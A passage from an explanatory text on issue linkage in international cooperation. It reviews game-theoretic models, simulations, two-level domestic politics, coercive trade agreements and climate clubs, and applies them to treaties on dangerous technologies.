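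In Spagnolo's model, rules against linkage, such as trade-law limits on retaliation across issues, can only make countries worse off, because countries can always choose not to link issues. But the model leaves out the time and money needed to negotiate and administer a larger agreement, and it assumes that every government sees everything the others do.

Limão asked when linking trade to environmental policy would strengthen cooperation on both. In Limão's model, two similar countries each set a tariff on imports and a tax on polluting production. Without an agreement, they set tariffs too high, because foreign exporters bear part of the cost, and they set pollution taxes too low if some of the pollution crosses the border. An agreement can improve on this, but the countries are too impatient to sustain the ideal policies on both issues.

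Suppose first that the two policies are unrelated, like tariffs on cars and rules on whaling. If tariffs are easier to enforce, linking the two leads to stricter environmental rules but also higher tariffs. Governments accept this because removing the last small tariff would gain them almost nothing and would increase the temptation to cheat. Keeping that tariff frees some enforcement power for the environment. But consumers pay more for imports and may oppose the link. Limão cites an experiment by Owen Phillips and Charles Mason in which contact across two markets similarly raised cooperation in one and lowered it in the other.

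Linkage can create enforcement when breaking both promises at once gains a government less than the sum of breaking each alone. For example, a higher tariff shelters domestic producers, who then produce and pollute more, which gives the government a stronger reason to keep its pollution tax. Limão calls the two policies complements because a higher tariff makes a higher tax more valuable. This is the same idea as Spagnolo's substitutes, because a government that cheats on both promises raises its tariff and lowers its tax.

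Limão finds that three conditions are necessary for this:

- The pollution must cross borders.
- Governments must care a lot about the damage, which makes the result less likely for poor countries.
- Producers who compete with imports must not have too much political influence. A tariff increases their output, so a pollution tax costs them more, and a government that favours them gains more from cutting it.

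By this reasoning, a general threat to raise tariffs over a weapons programme would only move enforcement from trade to weapons, because the two issues are largely unrelated. Linking a danger to trade in the goods whose production causes it is more likely to create new enforcement. Moving enforcement can still be worthwhile, as in the example with a δ of 0.6, where trade had enough slack to protect the technology agreement without weakening cooperation on trade.

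### Hidden breaches and false alarms

Linkage can make up for weak inspections. Suppose others see a breach on trade immediately, but detect a breach on technology only with probability ψ. When δ is 0.6 and the linked loss of 4 replaces R − P, Dasdan's condition becomes 0.4 × 3 ≤ 0.6 × ψ × 4, which holds if the chance of detection is at least one in two. Without the link, a state would race even if detection were certain.

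False alarms make linkage less valuable. Suppose inspectors catch every real breach of the technology agreement but also report a false breach in one period out of ten. A strict link then lasts ten periods on average before a false alarm ends both agreements. When δ is 0.6, so that later periods count for less, this lowers the value of the linked agreements to each state from 20 to 18.7. Trading freely while racing on the technology is worth 17.5, so the link is still worth having. But if false alarms occur in more than one period in six, the agreements' expected future value is so low that each state does better by cheating on both immediately.

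The problem is worse when both issues produce false alarms. Thomas considered firms that cannot tell whether a fall in sales comes from weak demand or a rival's secret price cut. In the example, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad signal, and the firms respond by giving up on collusion.

| Chance that collusion survives in… | Both markets | One market | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
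| Separate markets | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Strictly linked markets | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

Linking the markets doesn't change the chance that collusion survives in all of them, but it makes collusion fail in every market whenever it would otherwise have failed in only some. The average number of markets in which collusion survives therefore falls from 1.5 to about 1.1.

States could link issues more carefully by punishing mildly after one bad signal and severely after two at once. Thomas found that this approach can raise firms' profits, but only if both markets are noisy enough. If one issue never produces a false alarm, a state that cheats only on the other will never set off the severe punishment. This is a problem for proposals to protect hard-to-monitor agreements on weapons or pathogens by linking them to easily monitored trade. In Thomas's model, linking a transparent market to a noisy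 one adds nothing if the firms could already sustain some collusion in the noisy one. If they could sustain none, linkage can help unless bad signals are too common, as they are in the example with one false alarm in ten periods.

States can reduce the damage from false alarms by suspending cooperation temporarily instead of ending it permanently, or by investigating before they respond. Both also weaken the penalty for cheating. A state that expects a long inquiry can keep its gains from cheating for longer, and the earlier calculation for slow responses showed how quickly such a delay raises the minimum δ.

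### The case for keeping agreements separate

An agreement can also end without cheating or false alarms, because it turns out badly for one of its members. The earlier comparison of two separate agreements with a package uses a model from *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019). Ringfencing means keeping agreements separate so that a state can leave one and stay in the others. The paper uses Brexit as an example of linkage. The United Kingdom would arguably have liked to keep free trade in goods with the EU while leaving the rules on free movement of workers, but EU membership did not allow it.

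A package does better than ringfencing only if a good result on either issue outweighs a bad result on the other and the bad results are small enough. For two agreements with the same payoffs, a good result has to be more than 2 − q times as large as a bad one, where q is the chance of a good result. When q is one half, the threshold is 1.5, which is why the earlier package, with a good result of 4, was better when a bad one was −2 but not when it was −3. The 2019 working paper gives a stricter condition, but its algebra mistakenly includes a country's loss from two bad results at once, which the country would avoid by leaving.

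Long and colleagues also found that packages do worst when one agreement is much more likely to succeed than the other. Suppose the payoffs are still 4 and −2, but one agreement has a 90% chance of turning out well for each country and the other has a 10% chance. Separately, the agreements are worth an average of 3.28 to each country, nearly all of it from the safer one, but as a package they are worth only 2.15. This is a reason not to make an established trade agreement depend on an untested inspection scheme.

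Their model contains no cheating, so it leaves out the extra enforcement that a link can provide. States can get some of both benefits by linking only part of a valuable agreement. If the gains and losses from trade shrink in proportion to the share linked, then at a δ of 0.6 states need to put only 3/7 of their trade at risk to protect the technology agreement. The other 4/7 can continue whatever happens to that agreement.

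### Can players learn to link?

These calculations show whether cooperation can last once players have settled on it, but not whether players would reach it. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) used computer simulations to study whether they would. In a multichannel game, the same players play several repeated games at the same time. The main simulation used two prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, a player could give up 1 point to give the other player 5 points in the first game, and give up 1 point to give the other player 3 points in the second.

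Each simulation had 50 players, all of whom defected every time at first. A player's strategy set its probability of cooperating based on what the other player did in the previous round. From time to time, a player either tried a random new strategy or compared its payoff with another player's and tended to copy that player's strategy if it had earned more. In the unlinked version, players could respond to a defection only in the game where it happened, while in the linked version they could respond in either game or both.

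| Rate of cooperation | Unlinked | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| High-benefit game | 74.1% | 87.2% |
| Low-benefit game | 37.5% | 64.4% |

Linkage increased cooperation most in the low-benefit game and didn't reduce it in the other one. Successful players in the linked version used a strategy that Donahue and colleagues call Linked Tit-for-Tat. These players became less likely to cooperate in both games if the other player defected in either one.

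Without linkage, a player in the model who wants to deter defection can forgive it at most 80% of the time in the high-benefit game and 67% of the time in the low-benefit game. With linkage, the limit applies only to a weighted average across the two games, so after a defection in the low-benefit game, a player can keep cooperating there every time as long as it cuts its cooperation in the high-benefit game to 80%. In this purest form of enforcement linkage, the entire punishment falls on the other issue.

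The simulations also qualify Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result. Linking two identical games does not change which outcomes are possible, but it increases the number of strategies that can sustain full cooperation, so players are more likely to find one. Linkage also makes these strategies last longer. More than 18,000 random new strategies had to appear before one displaced a fully cooperative strategy, compared with about 1,000 without linkage.

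Linkage slightly reduced cooperation in some coordination games, in which players can cooperate even without repetition. Linking a stag hunt over a catastrophic risk to another issue may therefore help little or even do some harm.

Other simulations suggest that results depend on who meets whom. In *Emergent route towards cooperation in interacting games* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021), players judge a strategy in one game partly by payoffs in another. This raised cooperation when players interacted only with their neighbours, but not when anyone could meet anyone. These players did not use the threats and responses that produce the results of Donahue and colleagues, which may explain why the findings differ. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* (Basak and Sengupta, 2024) extends the multichannel model to players who have different partners in different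 games. This is closer to the position of states, which can use trade to punish a weapons programme only if they trade with the country that runs it.

In some repeated games, one player can use a zero-determinant strategy to force a fixed relationship between the players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other player gets at least 3 when the first cooperates and at most 1 when the first defects. By switching between cooperation and defection in the right way, the first player can hold the other's average payoff at any chosen level from 1 to 3.

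Ueda (2025), in *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, proved that a player can fix the other's total payoff across several linked games only if it can fix the other's payoff in at least one of them separately. A state that cannot control its rival's payoff on any single issue therefore cannot gain that control by linking issues. Ueda's example combines the dilemma above with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins 1 and the other loses 1, and in which neither can fix the other's payoff. Control over the dilemma lets a player fix the other's total across both games, but only at 2. Ueda also proved that in symmetric games, a player can force equal total payoffs only if it can force equal payoffs in every game.

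These models fit states poorly. Governments do not belong to a population of 50 similar players who copy whoever is doing best, and they cannot try out random strategies when a failed experiment could mean nuclear war. Donahue and colleagues also assume that players care about the distant future as much as the present, and that mistakes are rare. Their cooperation rates therefore show which way linkage can push behaviour, but are not forecasts for any treaty. The simplest multichannel models also have only two players in each game, so they are little help in studying penalties on states that stay outside an agreement.

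Apart from Limão's model, which includes lobbies, and Spagnolo's, which includes separate agencies, the models in this section treat the state as a single player when it decides whether to punish. But when a government suspends trade over a breach of an arms agreement, its exporters and consumers bear much of the cost. If they can stop the government from carrying out its threat, a foreign government has little reason to believe the threat.

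## How does politics inside each state change the bargain?

Exporters who would lose from a trade sanction are one of many domestic groups that a leader has to satisfy. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described leaders as playing a two-level game, dealing with foreign governments at one level and with legislators, ministries, interest groups and members of their own party at the other. Leaders can lose their jobs at home over a concession that makes sense in the international negotiation.

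Ratification links the international and domestic negotiations. Putnam uses the term for any domestic decision that an agreement needs before it can take effect, whether or not there is a formal vote. A trade union can refuse to ratify an austerity programme by withholding its cooperation. Dictatorships have ratification in this sense too, because generals or party factions may be able to block a deal. A state's win-set is all the international agreements that would be ratified at home. Two states have to ratify the same text, so they can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

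### How another issue changes the votes

Suppose states A and B are negotiating limits on a dangerous technology, on a scale from 0 (no restraint) to 10 (a complete ban). A can ratify at most 4. B needs at least 6, because its legislature thinks a weaker treaty is not worth what B would give up. Their win-sets (the treaties each can ratify) do not overlap, so there is no deal.

A's limit comes from its legislature, which has 100 members and needs 51 votes to ratify a treaty. B could also offer to open its market to A's exports.

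| Members of A's legislature | Most restraint they accept | Most they accept with access to B's market |
|---|---|---|
| 45 who worry most about the technology | 8 | 8 |
| 20 from exporting districts | 4 | 7 |
| 35 from districts that develop the technology | 2 | 2 |

Without market access, a treaty at 4 gets 65 votes, but anything stricter gets only 45. Market access brings the exporters into the coalition and raises A's limit to 7. The two countries can now agree on anything from 6 to 7.

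Putnam called this synergistic linkage. The exporters always wanted access to B's market, but A's legislature could not open that market by itself. The international bargain gives the legislature that option without changing the exporters' preferences. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argued that linkage can similarly overcome domestic resistance to freer farm trade.

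Earlier examples of packages counted each country's total gain, but in a two-level game it matters more who within the country gains. Even large benefits from market access would not change any votes if they all went to the 45 members who already support a strict treaty. Putnam therefore argued that negotiators should value a concession by how much it raises the chance of ratification.

An added issue can also shrink the win-set. Suppose B will open its market only if A does the same, and 15 of the 45 worried members represent districts that compete with imports from B. If those 15 vote against the package, a treaty at 6 or 7 gets only 50 votes, one too few. A can now ratify a restraint level of at most 2, less than it could have ratified without a trade deal. Opening B's market could cause similar trouble in B if farmers there demand more restraint from A in return for accepting foreign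 competition.

The voting rule also matters. If A needed a two-thirds majority, as the US Senate requires for arms treaties, 65 votes would not be enough, and A's limit would be 2 with or without market access.

Putnam's main example of a successful package is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and US president Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on domestic oil. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted on its own. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus while pretending to resist it. Putnam concluded that foreign pressure and domestic support were both necessary, but accepted that it is hard to know what would have happened without the summit.

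These governments were allies, and the same pressure from a rival is more likely to cause a backlash. Publicity can also hurt negotiations because it often draws in people who care less about the harm of failing to reach an agreement, which is one reason diplomats value secrecy.

Disagreement at home sometimes makes a deal easier. Suppose 45% of voters would accept only treaty X, 45% would accept only treaty Y, and 10% would accept either. Each treaty can win 55% of the vote, so the leader can sign whichever one the foreign government prefers. This works only when people disagree about what kind of treaty they want. Putnam thought that in arms talks, almost everyone at home wants the other side to concede more, and people differ mainly in how far they would risk failure to get those concessions. Division of this kind makes ratification harder.

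### Strength from a small win-set

If A could ratify up to 8 and B needed at least 6, splitting the difference would give a treaty at 7. If A could ratify only up to 7, the treaty would be at 6.5, closer to what A wants. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators who visibly cannot concede may get the other side to concede instead. During talks over the Panama Canal, for instance, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. An entrenched dictator would find it harder to make such a claim convincingly.

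A small win-set also makes failure more likely. Suppose A's leader would accept any treaty up to 8 and values a treaty by how far it falls below 8. B values a treaty by how far it exceeds B's minimum, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8. A's legislature sets a limit before the talks reveal that minimum. If the limit is above the minimum, the two sides settle halfway between the limit and the minimum. Otherwise, there is no deal.

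| Limit set by A's legislature | Chance of a deal | Average gain to A | Average gain to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 75% | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.06 |

A does better with a limit of 7 than with a limit of 8, even though the lower limit prevents one deal in four. The two countries' combined gain falls from 2 to about 1.9. When the treaty concerns a global risk, other countries also lose protection when a deal fails, but they have no say in A's limit.

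Putnam distinguished two ways a state can fail to keep its word. In voluntary defection, a leader breaks a promise to gain from it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it ratified. For example, American negotiators agreed in the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change.

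At Bonn, the other governments worried more about whether Carter could keep his promise to end oil price controls than about whether he would cheat. The agreement had no safeguards against cheating, but Carter kept his promise even though Germany and Japan had carried out theirs more than six months before he decided to end the controls.

Enforcement linkage does less to prevent involuntary defection, where a leader wants to comply but is blocked at home, than to prevent deliberate cheating. A threat to close a market helps such a leader only if it changes the votes of the people blocking the agreement. Putnam therefore recommended aiming trade retaliation at uncommitted groups. It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of defection apart, since a leader who wants to cheat can blame the legislature.

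Leaders can block agreements too. Putnam cites evidence that in 1919 perhaps 80% of the US Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, and the treaty failed. A leader's opposition can therefore make the range of possible deals much narrower than the overlap between the two win-sets.

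### Does constraint really give bargaining power?

Later models produced mixed results. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993) found that the effect of domestic constraints depends on who is uncertain about what. If leaders know what their domestic groups will accept, constraints may or may not improve their terms, but ratification is not difficult because leaders can avoid signing treaties that would fail. If leaders are unsure, ratification can fail, although a constrained leader may still do better on average than an unconstrained one. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida, 1996) found that when both sides are constrained, they tend to divide the gains fairly equally.

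*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) models an executive who negotiates a trade agreement that the legislature has to approve. Without elections, a more protectionist legislature helps the executive win foreign concessions only if it is not too hawkish. With an election, the executive is less sure what the legislature will accept. Greater division between the two then makes ratification more likely to fail and weakens the executive's influence over the foreign government. A government negotiating limits on a weapon shortly before an election could face the same problem.

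Many agreements never go to a formal ratification vote. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that the main constraint is often the leader's need to win the next election. A leader could therefore reject a useful treaty if its burdens come before the election and its benefits come after.

Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, criticised the assumption that domestic groups only compare a treaty with having no treaty. Under that assumption, the need for ratification makes no difference if everyone fears a catastrophe enough to prefer any treaty to none. But a legislature that expects more talks may reject an acceptable treaty in the hope of a better one. In Humphreys's model, this usually helps the negotiator, except in extreme cases where negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. With a catastrophic risk, though, another round of talks also prolongs the time without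 protection.

Many of these results depend on assumptions about preferences. *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process* credits this finding to Hammond and Prins, who worked systematically through the possible combinations of preferences. The models therefore do not support a general rule that tying a leader's hands is good strategy.

Evidence from trade negotiations gives the idea some support. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) draws on 75 cases in which the United States used a law that allows retaliation against unfair trade practices. American negotiators did worse against governments that faced more domestic constraints. They also did worse against the EU, where several member states could block a deal, than against Japan, where a government with a parliamentary majority faced no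 such veto. But relative to the size of their economies, Japan was about four times as exposed as the United States to a trade war between the two, while the EU and the United States were about equally exposed. Some of the EU's success may therefore have come from its economic weight.

The Uruguay Round of world trade talks, which began in 1986, is a closer test. In 1987 the United States proposed ending all farm subsidies by 2000. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, could offer only what its most reluctant member would accept, and France wanted to keep export subsidies. The deadlock helped keep the round from finishing as planned in December 1990. The Community's negotiators later gained more freedom, and in November 1992 they agreed with the United States to cut the volume of subsidised farm exports by 21%.

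France objected and regained its power to block the deal. The United States then made further concessions, and the round ended in December 1993. Clark and colleagues see this as evidence for Schelling's argument, and the French veto does seem to have won better terms. But the veto had also contributed to years of deadlock, and the first agreement became possible only after it had weakened. Such delay would be more dangerous in talks over a fast-growing risk.

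### How a breach at home can end cooperation abroad

Domestic politics can also help enforce an agreement after ratification. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to two levels, with a government playing one game with a foreign state and another with a domestic partner, such as a party in its coalition. If the games are linked, a breach in either can end cooperation in both, so a player that was not the victim also punishes the government. The coalition party stops cooperating with a government that breaks a treaty, and the foreign state leaves the treaty if the government breaks its promises at home.

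Suppose that A's government would gain 3 now by breaking an arms agreement, but lose future cooperation worth 2 today. By breaking its bargain with the coalition party, it would gain 1 and lose 4. If the levels are separate, the government breaks the arms agreement and keeps the coalition bargain. In Lohmann's terms, it has a credibility deficit of 1 abroad and a credibility surplus of 3 at home. If the levels are linked, it would gain 4 by breaking both agreements and lose 6, so it keeps both. A surplus abroad can support a promise at home in the same way.

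The link works only if the coalition party is willing to punish a breach that did not hurt it directly. It might do so if its voters care about the treaty, or if it thinks a government that cheats foreigners will cheat it next. The link restrains only A, so B must be credible enough without it.

Lohmann also found that governments do better under some conditions to keep the levels separate. As with two linked issues, both agreements fail if the surplus from one is too small to cover the deficit in the other. For instance, if A's government valued keeping the coalition party at only 1.5, it would gain 4 by breaking both agreements and lose only 3.5.

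An unstable coalition is another reason to separate the levels. Suppose that each year the coalition has a 10% chance of collapsing and the arms agreement has an independent 5% chance. The arms agreement then has a 77% chance of lasting five years on its own, but only a 46% chance if the collapse of either one ends both.

States can limit this damage by punishing the leader rather than the country. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* examines a strategy in which foreign states refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated until that leader leaves office. This gives citizens a reason to remove the leader, but the threat should have less effect on a leader who is hard for them to remove.

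Strong domestic institutions do not always make international cooperation easier. Conconi and Perroni's *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?* finds that governments may sustain good policies most easily when they cannot bind themselves at home, especially if those policies have large effects on other countries. One possible reason is that a government with reliable institutions has less to fear if cooperation abroad fails. This raises the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation, as the lead from a breakout does.

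### Firms, provinces and blocs

Firms and provinces can restrain a dangerous activity before their national government does. Whether this helps depends partly on how easily the activity can move. Suppose a province restricts a risky kind of research. Complying costs a firm 3 a year if its rivals elsewhere are exempt, but only 1 if the same rule covers them. If moving away would cost 4 a year, the firm stays. It would then save 2 a year if the rule spread to its rivals, so it has a reason to lobby for a national law and then a treaty. This may be one motive when AI companies call for the whole industry to slow down. If moving would cost only 2 a year, the firm leaves, and the province loses an employer without making the world safer.

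A rule on what firms may sell in a province is harder to escape than a rule on what they may do there, because a firm that moves its laboratory elsewhere must still follow the sales rule to sell its products in the province. But a sales rule gives little control over a weapons programme or a research project with nothing to sell.

Local rules can also change the national win-set. If most of A's developers already comply with a local restraint of 5, they would have to do little more to comply with a treaty at 6. Some of the legislators who opposed anything above 2 might then accept the treaty, which would make a deal with B possible even without market access. But A would also have less to trade, since B has little reason to offer anything in return for restraint that it expects A to maintain anyway.

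Suppose a local rule removes 10 units of a dangerous activity, but a share m of that activity moves elsewhere, where each unit is r times as dangerous. Total danger then falls by 10(1 − mr). If 30% moves to equally safe places, danger falls by 7, but if 60% moves to places where weak oversight makes it twice as dangerous, danger rises by 2.

A national limit can also cancel out local emissions cuts. Under emissions trading, a government issues a fixed number of permits to pollute and lets firms trade them. If it issues permits for 100 units and a city cuts its emissions by 5, firms elsewhere can buy the spare permits and emit 5 more. The total stays at 100 unless the government withdraws the spare permits. Governments can also link their carbon markets. Green, Sterner and Wagner (2014) concluded in *The Politics of Market Linkage* that linking may help governments learn and build political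 support, but cannot replace close international coordination.

Blocs add a level above the state. Clark and colleagues describe EU trade policy as a three-level game. Domestic groups put pressure on each member government, the members agree on a negotiating mandate, and the European Commission bargains with other countries. Common rules prevent firms from avoiding restrictions by moving between members. Suppose that when one member removes 10 units of an activity, 4 move to other members and 2 leave the bloc, so the global total falls by 4. If the same rule covers every member and 2 units still leave the bloc for every 10 removed, the global total falls by 8 for every 10 removed.

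Each extra level is also another place where an agreement can fail. If each of 12 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all of them accept is 54%. With 27 members, it falls to 25%. Majority voting would make approval much more likely, but it would also remove the kind of veto that France used to win concessions. Under either voting rule, firms can still move their activities to countries outside the bloc, which may welcome them.

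## Can a group of states make the others join?

A bloc that restricts a dangerous activity can offer outside countries something for joining, or it can penalize them on another issue for staying out, which is called participation linkage. That other issue is usually trade, because a state can withdraw trade from one partner at a time.

Protection from a shared risk is a global public good, so every country benefits whether or not it helps to provide it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain why this makes cooperation harder to enforce than free trade. Trade among five countries consists of ten two-country relationships, and each pair can play its own repeated prisoner's dilemma. If B raises its tariffs on A, A can raise its tariffs on B without hurting C, D or E. A public good puts all five countries in one game, so if A contributes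 less to punish B, it also hurts the other three.

Suppose that five countries, A to E, can each either keep 5 or contribute to a public good, which gives 2 to every country, including the contributor. Each country gets 3 more by not contributing, but they get 10 each if all contribute and only 5 each if none do. If B stops contributing and A stops in response, B loses 2 from A's response, but so do C, D and E. A also gains 3 by stopping, so the others cannot easily tell whether it is punishing B or free riding too.

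### Tariffs on countries that stay out

Barrett and Dannenberg model what they call a coercive trade agreement, in which members contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and impose a tariff on everyone else. A less coercive group could lower tariffs among its members and keep its tariffs on outsiders unchanged, but most tariffs are already so low that members would gain little.

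In trade between two countries, each gets *a* if it alone imposes a tariff, *b* if neither does, *c* if both do and *d* if only the other does, with *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. A country that doesn't contribute to the public good keeps α, and each contribution gives every country β, so the gain from free riding is α − β, which is 3 in the example. N is the number of countries.

Suppose first that outsiders cannot retaliate. Each country then compares the gain from free riding with (*a* − *b*)(N − 1), its gain from taxing everyone else's exports if it is the only member, and with (*b* − *d*)(N − 1), its loss from everyone else's tariffs if it is the only outsider. With a free-riding gain of 3, the results might be as follows.

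| Tariff gain to a lone member | Tariff loss to a lone outsider | Game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | No country |
| 4 | 2 | Chicken | Some countries |
| 2 | 4 | Stag hunt | All or none |
| 4 | 4 | Joining is always best | All |

In a game of chicken, only some states join. This is still useful against climate change, because every member's emissions cuts help. It is much less useful against an engineered pandemic, which a single outsider could start.

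Outsiders will retaliate if they can, because a country's best response to a tariff is to impose one too. A member then gets *c* rather than *a* from its trade with each outsider, and the outsider gets *c* rather than *d*. Joining becomes less attractive, and only the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt remain possible.

Let k be the number of other countries that have joined. A country that joins trades freely with those k members but has a tariff war with the other N − 1 − k countries. If it stays out, it has a tariff war with the members and trades freely with the rest. Joining is at least as good when

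(*b* − *c*)(2k − (N − 1)) ≥ α − β,

so the tipping point is

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(*b* − *c*)).

The first term is half of the other countries, and the second is the additional number needed to outweigh the gain from free riding. If the tipping point is greater than N − 1, a country prefers to stay out even when all the others have joined, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a stag hunt. The tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so a country that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining does better to stay out.

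Because countries differ in size, it makes more sense to count members' share of trade than the number of members. If V is what a country would lose from a tariff war with everyone, the same calculation gives a tipping point of 1/2 + (α − β)/(2V) of its trade. With a free-riding gain (α − β) of 3, members would have to account for 62.5% of the country's trade if V is 12 and 87.5% if V is 4. A few large importers can therefore get a country that sells mainly to them to join, but they have little influence over one that trades mostly with outsiders. Proposals to tie market access to AI safety certification would face the same limit.

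A treaty can reduce the risk of joining too early by taking effect only when enough countries have signed to pass the tipping point, beyond which every remaining country is better off joining than staying out. Until then, signatories have no obligations under the treaty. A country therefore loses nothing by signing, although the treaty still fails if too few governments recognize this.

### What 600 students did

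Barrett and Dannenberg tested these predictions with 600 students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five for small cash payments. Each chose between a red card, which meant contributing, and a black card, which meant free riding. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods.

The researchers set α at 5, β at 2 and *c* at 0. In the high-gain setting, free trade with each partner was worth 3, so the tipping point was 2 + 3/6, or 2.5 other members. In the low-gain setting it was worth 1, so the tipping point was 2 + 3/2, or 3.5. In the high-gain setting, a player therefore did better by joining if at least three of the four others joined, while in the low-gain setting all four had to join.

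Linking the issues could leave a group worse off. In the low-gain setting, each player got 14 if all five joined and 9 if nobody did. If two joined, they got 5 each and the three outsiders got 11 each, an average of 8.6. The same two contributions would have given the group an average of 11 if the issues had been separate.

Each group first played five rounds with the issues separate. It then voted four times on whether to link them, and played five more rounds after each vote. Barrett and Dannenberg compared three voting rules:

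- **One player:** a single vote was enough to link the issues for the whole group, and everyone was then free to contribute or not.
- **Majority:** linking took three votes out of five in the high-gain setting and four in the low-gain setting, but everyone was still free to contribute or not.
- **Committed majority:** linking took the same number of votes, but those who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

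The table shows the results after the last vote. The final column includes groups that kept the issues separate, so it does not depend on which groups chose to link them.

| Setting and rule | Groups that linked | Contributions in linked groups | Average payoff in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High gain, one player | 80% | 94% | 20.9 |
| High gain, majority | 85% | 97% | 20.9 |
| High gain, committed majority | 95% | 99% | 21.5 |
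| Low gain, one player | 75% | 72% | 11.8 |
| Low gain, majority | 40% | 90% | 11.3 |
| Low gain, committed majority | 75% | 100% | 13.1 |

The one-player rule made groups more likely to link the issues early, but less likely to succeed when they did. After the first vote in the low-gain setting, every group under that rule linked the issues, but players contributed only 58% of the time, and their average payoff was 10.8, compared with 11.3 before the vote. Under the committed-majority rule, only 40% of groups linked the issues at first, but every player in those groups contributed and received a payoff of 14.

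Delay did less lasting damage than failure to coordinate. Many groups that at first rejected the committed agreement adopted it later. But under the one-player rule, groups linked the issues and failed to coordinate in 18 cases, and in 15 of these the group either kept failing or gave up on linkage.

The commitment mattered because the first members could gain by leaving. When three players join in the high-gain setting, each has only two fellow members, which is below the tipping point of 2.5, so each gets 12 but could get 15 by leaving. The two outsiders each see three members, so they do better to join. If the first three stay until the others come in, all five get 22. The published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2022), also concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that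 majority.

The experiment probably understates the danger of a failed link. Groups that kept the issues separate automatically received the full gains from free trade, so a failed link could not damage trade once a group had abandoned it. Governments may find a tariff war harder to end. The players were also identical, whereas real states disagree about how much each should contribute.

### Climate clubs

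The best-known proposal for participation linkage is the climate club. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) describes a version in which each member uses a tax or tradable permits to keep its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Members also impose the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to persuade countries to join, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into making the goods.

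In an example from Nordhaus, the United States is deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without tariffs, but $44.1 billion better off if members put a 4% tariff on outsiders. The country would avoid a loss of $15.6 billion from the members' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders, whose exporters would bear part of the cost. About 70% of the trade incentive therefore comes from US tariffs against which the outsiders do not retaliate.

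The full model divides the world into 15 regions and tests four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. With a price of $50, the tariff had to be about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in, because cutting emissions was so expensive that many preferred to pay the tariff. With few members, the tariff also covered less of the outsiders' trade.

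Small penalties can thus support modest obligations, but not very demanding ones. With every region in the club, a carbon price of $25 would cut emissions by 18%, and a price of $100 would cut them by 72%. Economies that emit a lot of carbon for their size were the most reluctant to join. South Africa joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff, while the EU joined in 83%.

These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep such a promise, since fear of retaliation is what keeps tariffs low. They also point out that Nordhaus found the stable clubs with a computer search. If the underlying game is a stag hunt, having no club is stable too, and governments may never get from there to a stable club.

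Existing trade law is another obstacle. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi 2001) describes a 1991 panel ruling against an American ban on tuna from Mexico, whose fishing fleet did not meet American standards for protecting dolphins. The panel held that a country could not use trade restrictions to enforce its domestic laws abroad. Barrett and Dannenberg read later WTO rulings as more favourable to measures that many countries adopt together.

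Newer estimates support Nordhaus's choice of a broad penalty over a tax on the carbon in imports. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) modeled 64 countries and 40 industries and found that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would achieve only 3.4% of what globally optimal carbon pricing could. Linares (2025), in *En favor de los climate clubs*, notes that climate clubs did much better in the same model but questions whether governments could realistically form one.

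Border taxes do little because they miss most emissions. Nordhaus points out that the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* argues that border taxes also do not produce the right relative prices, because they are added to existing tariffs that governments did not design to reduce environmental harm.

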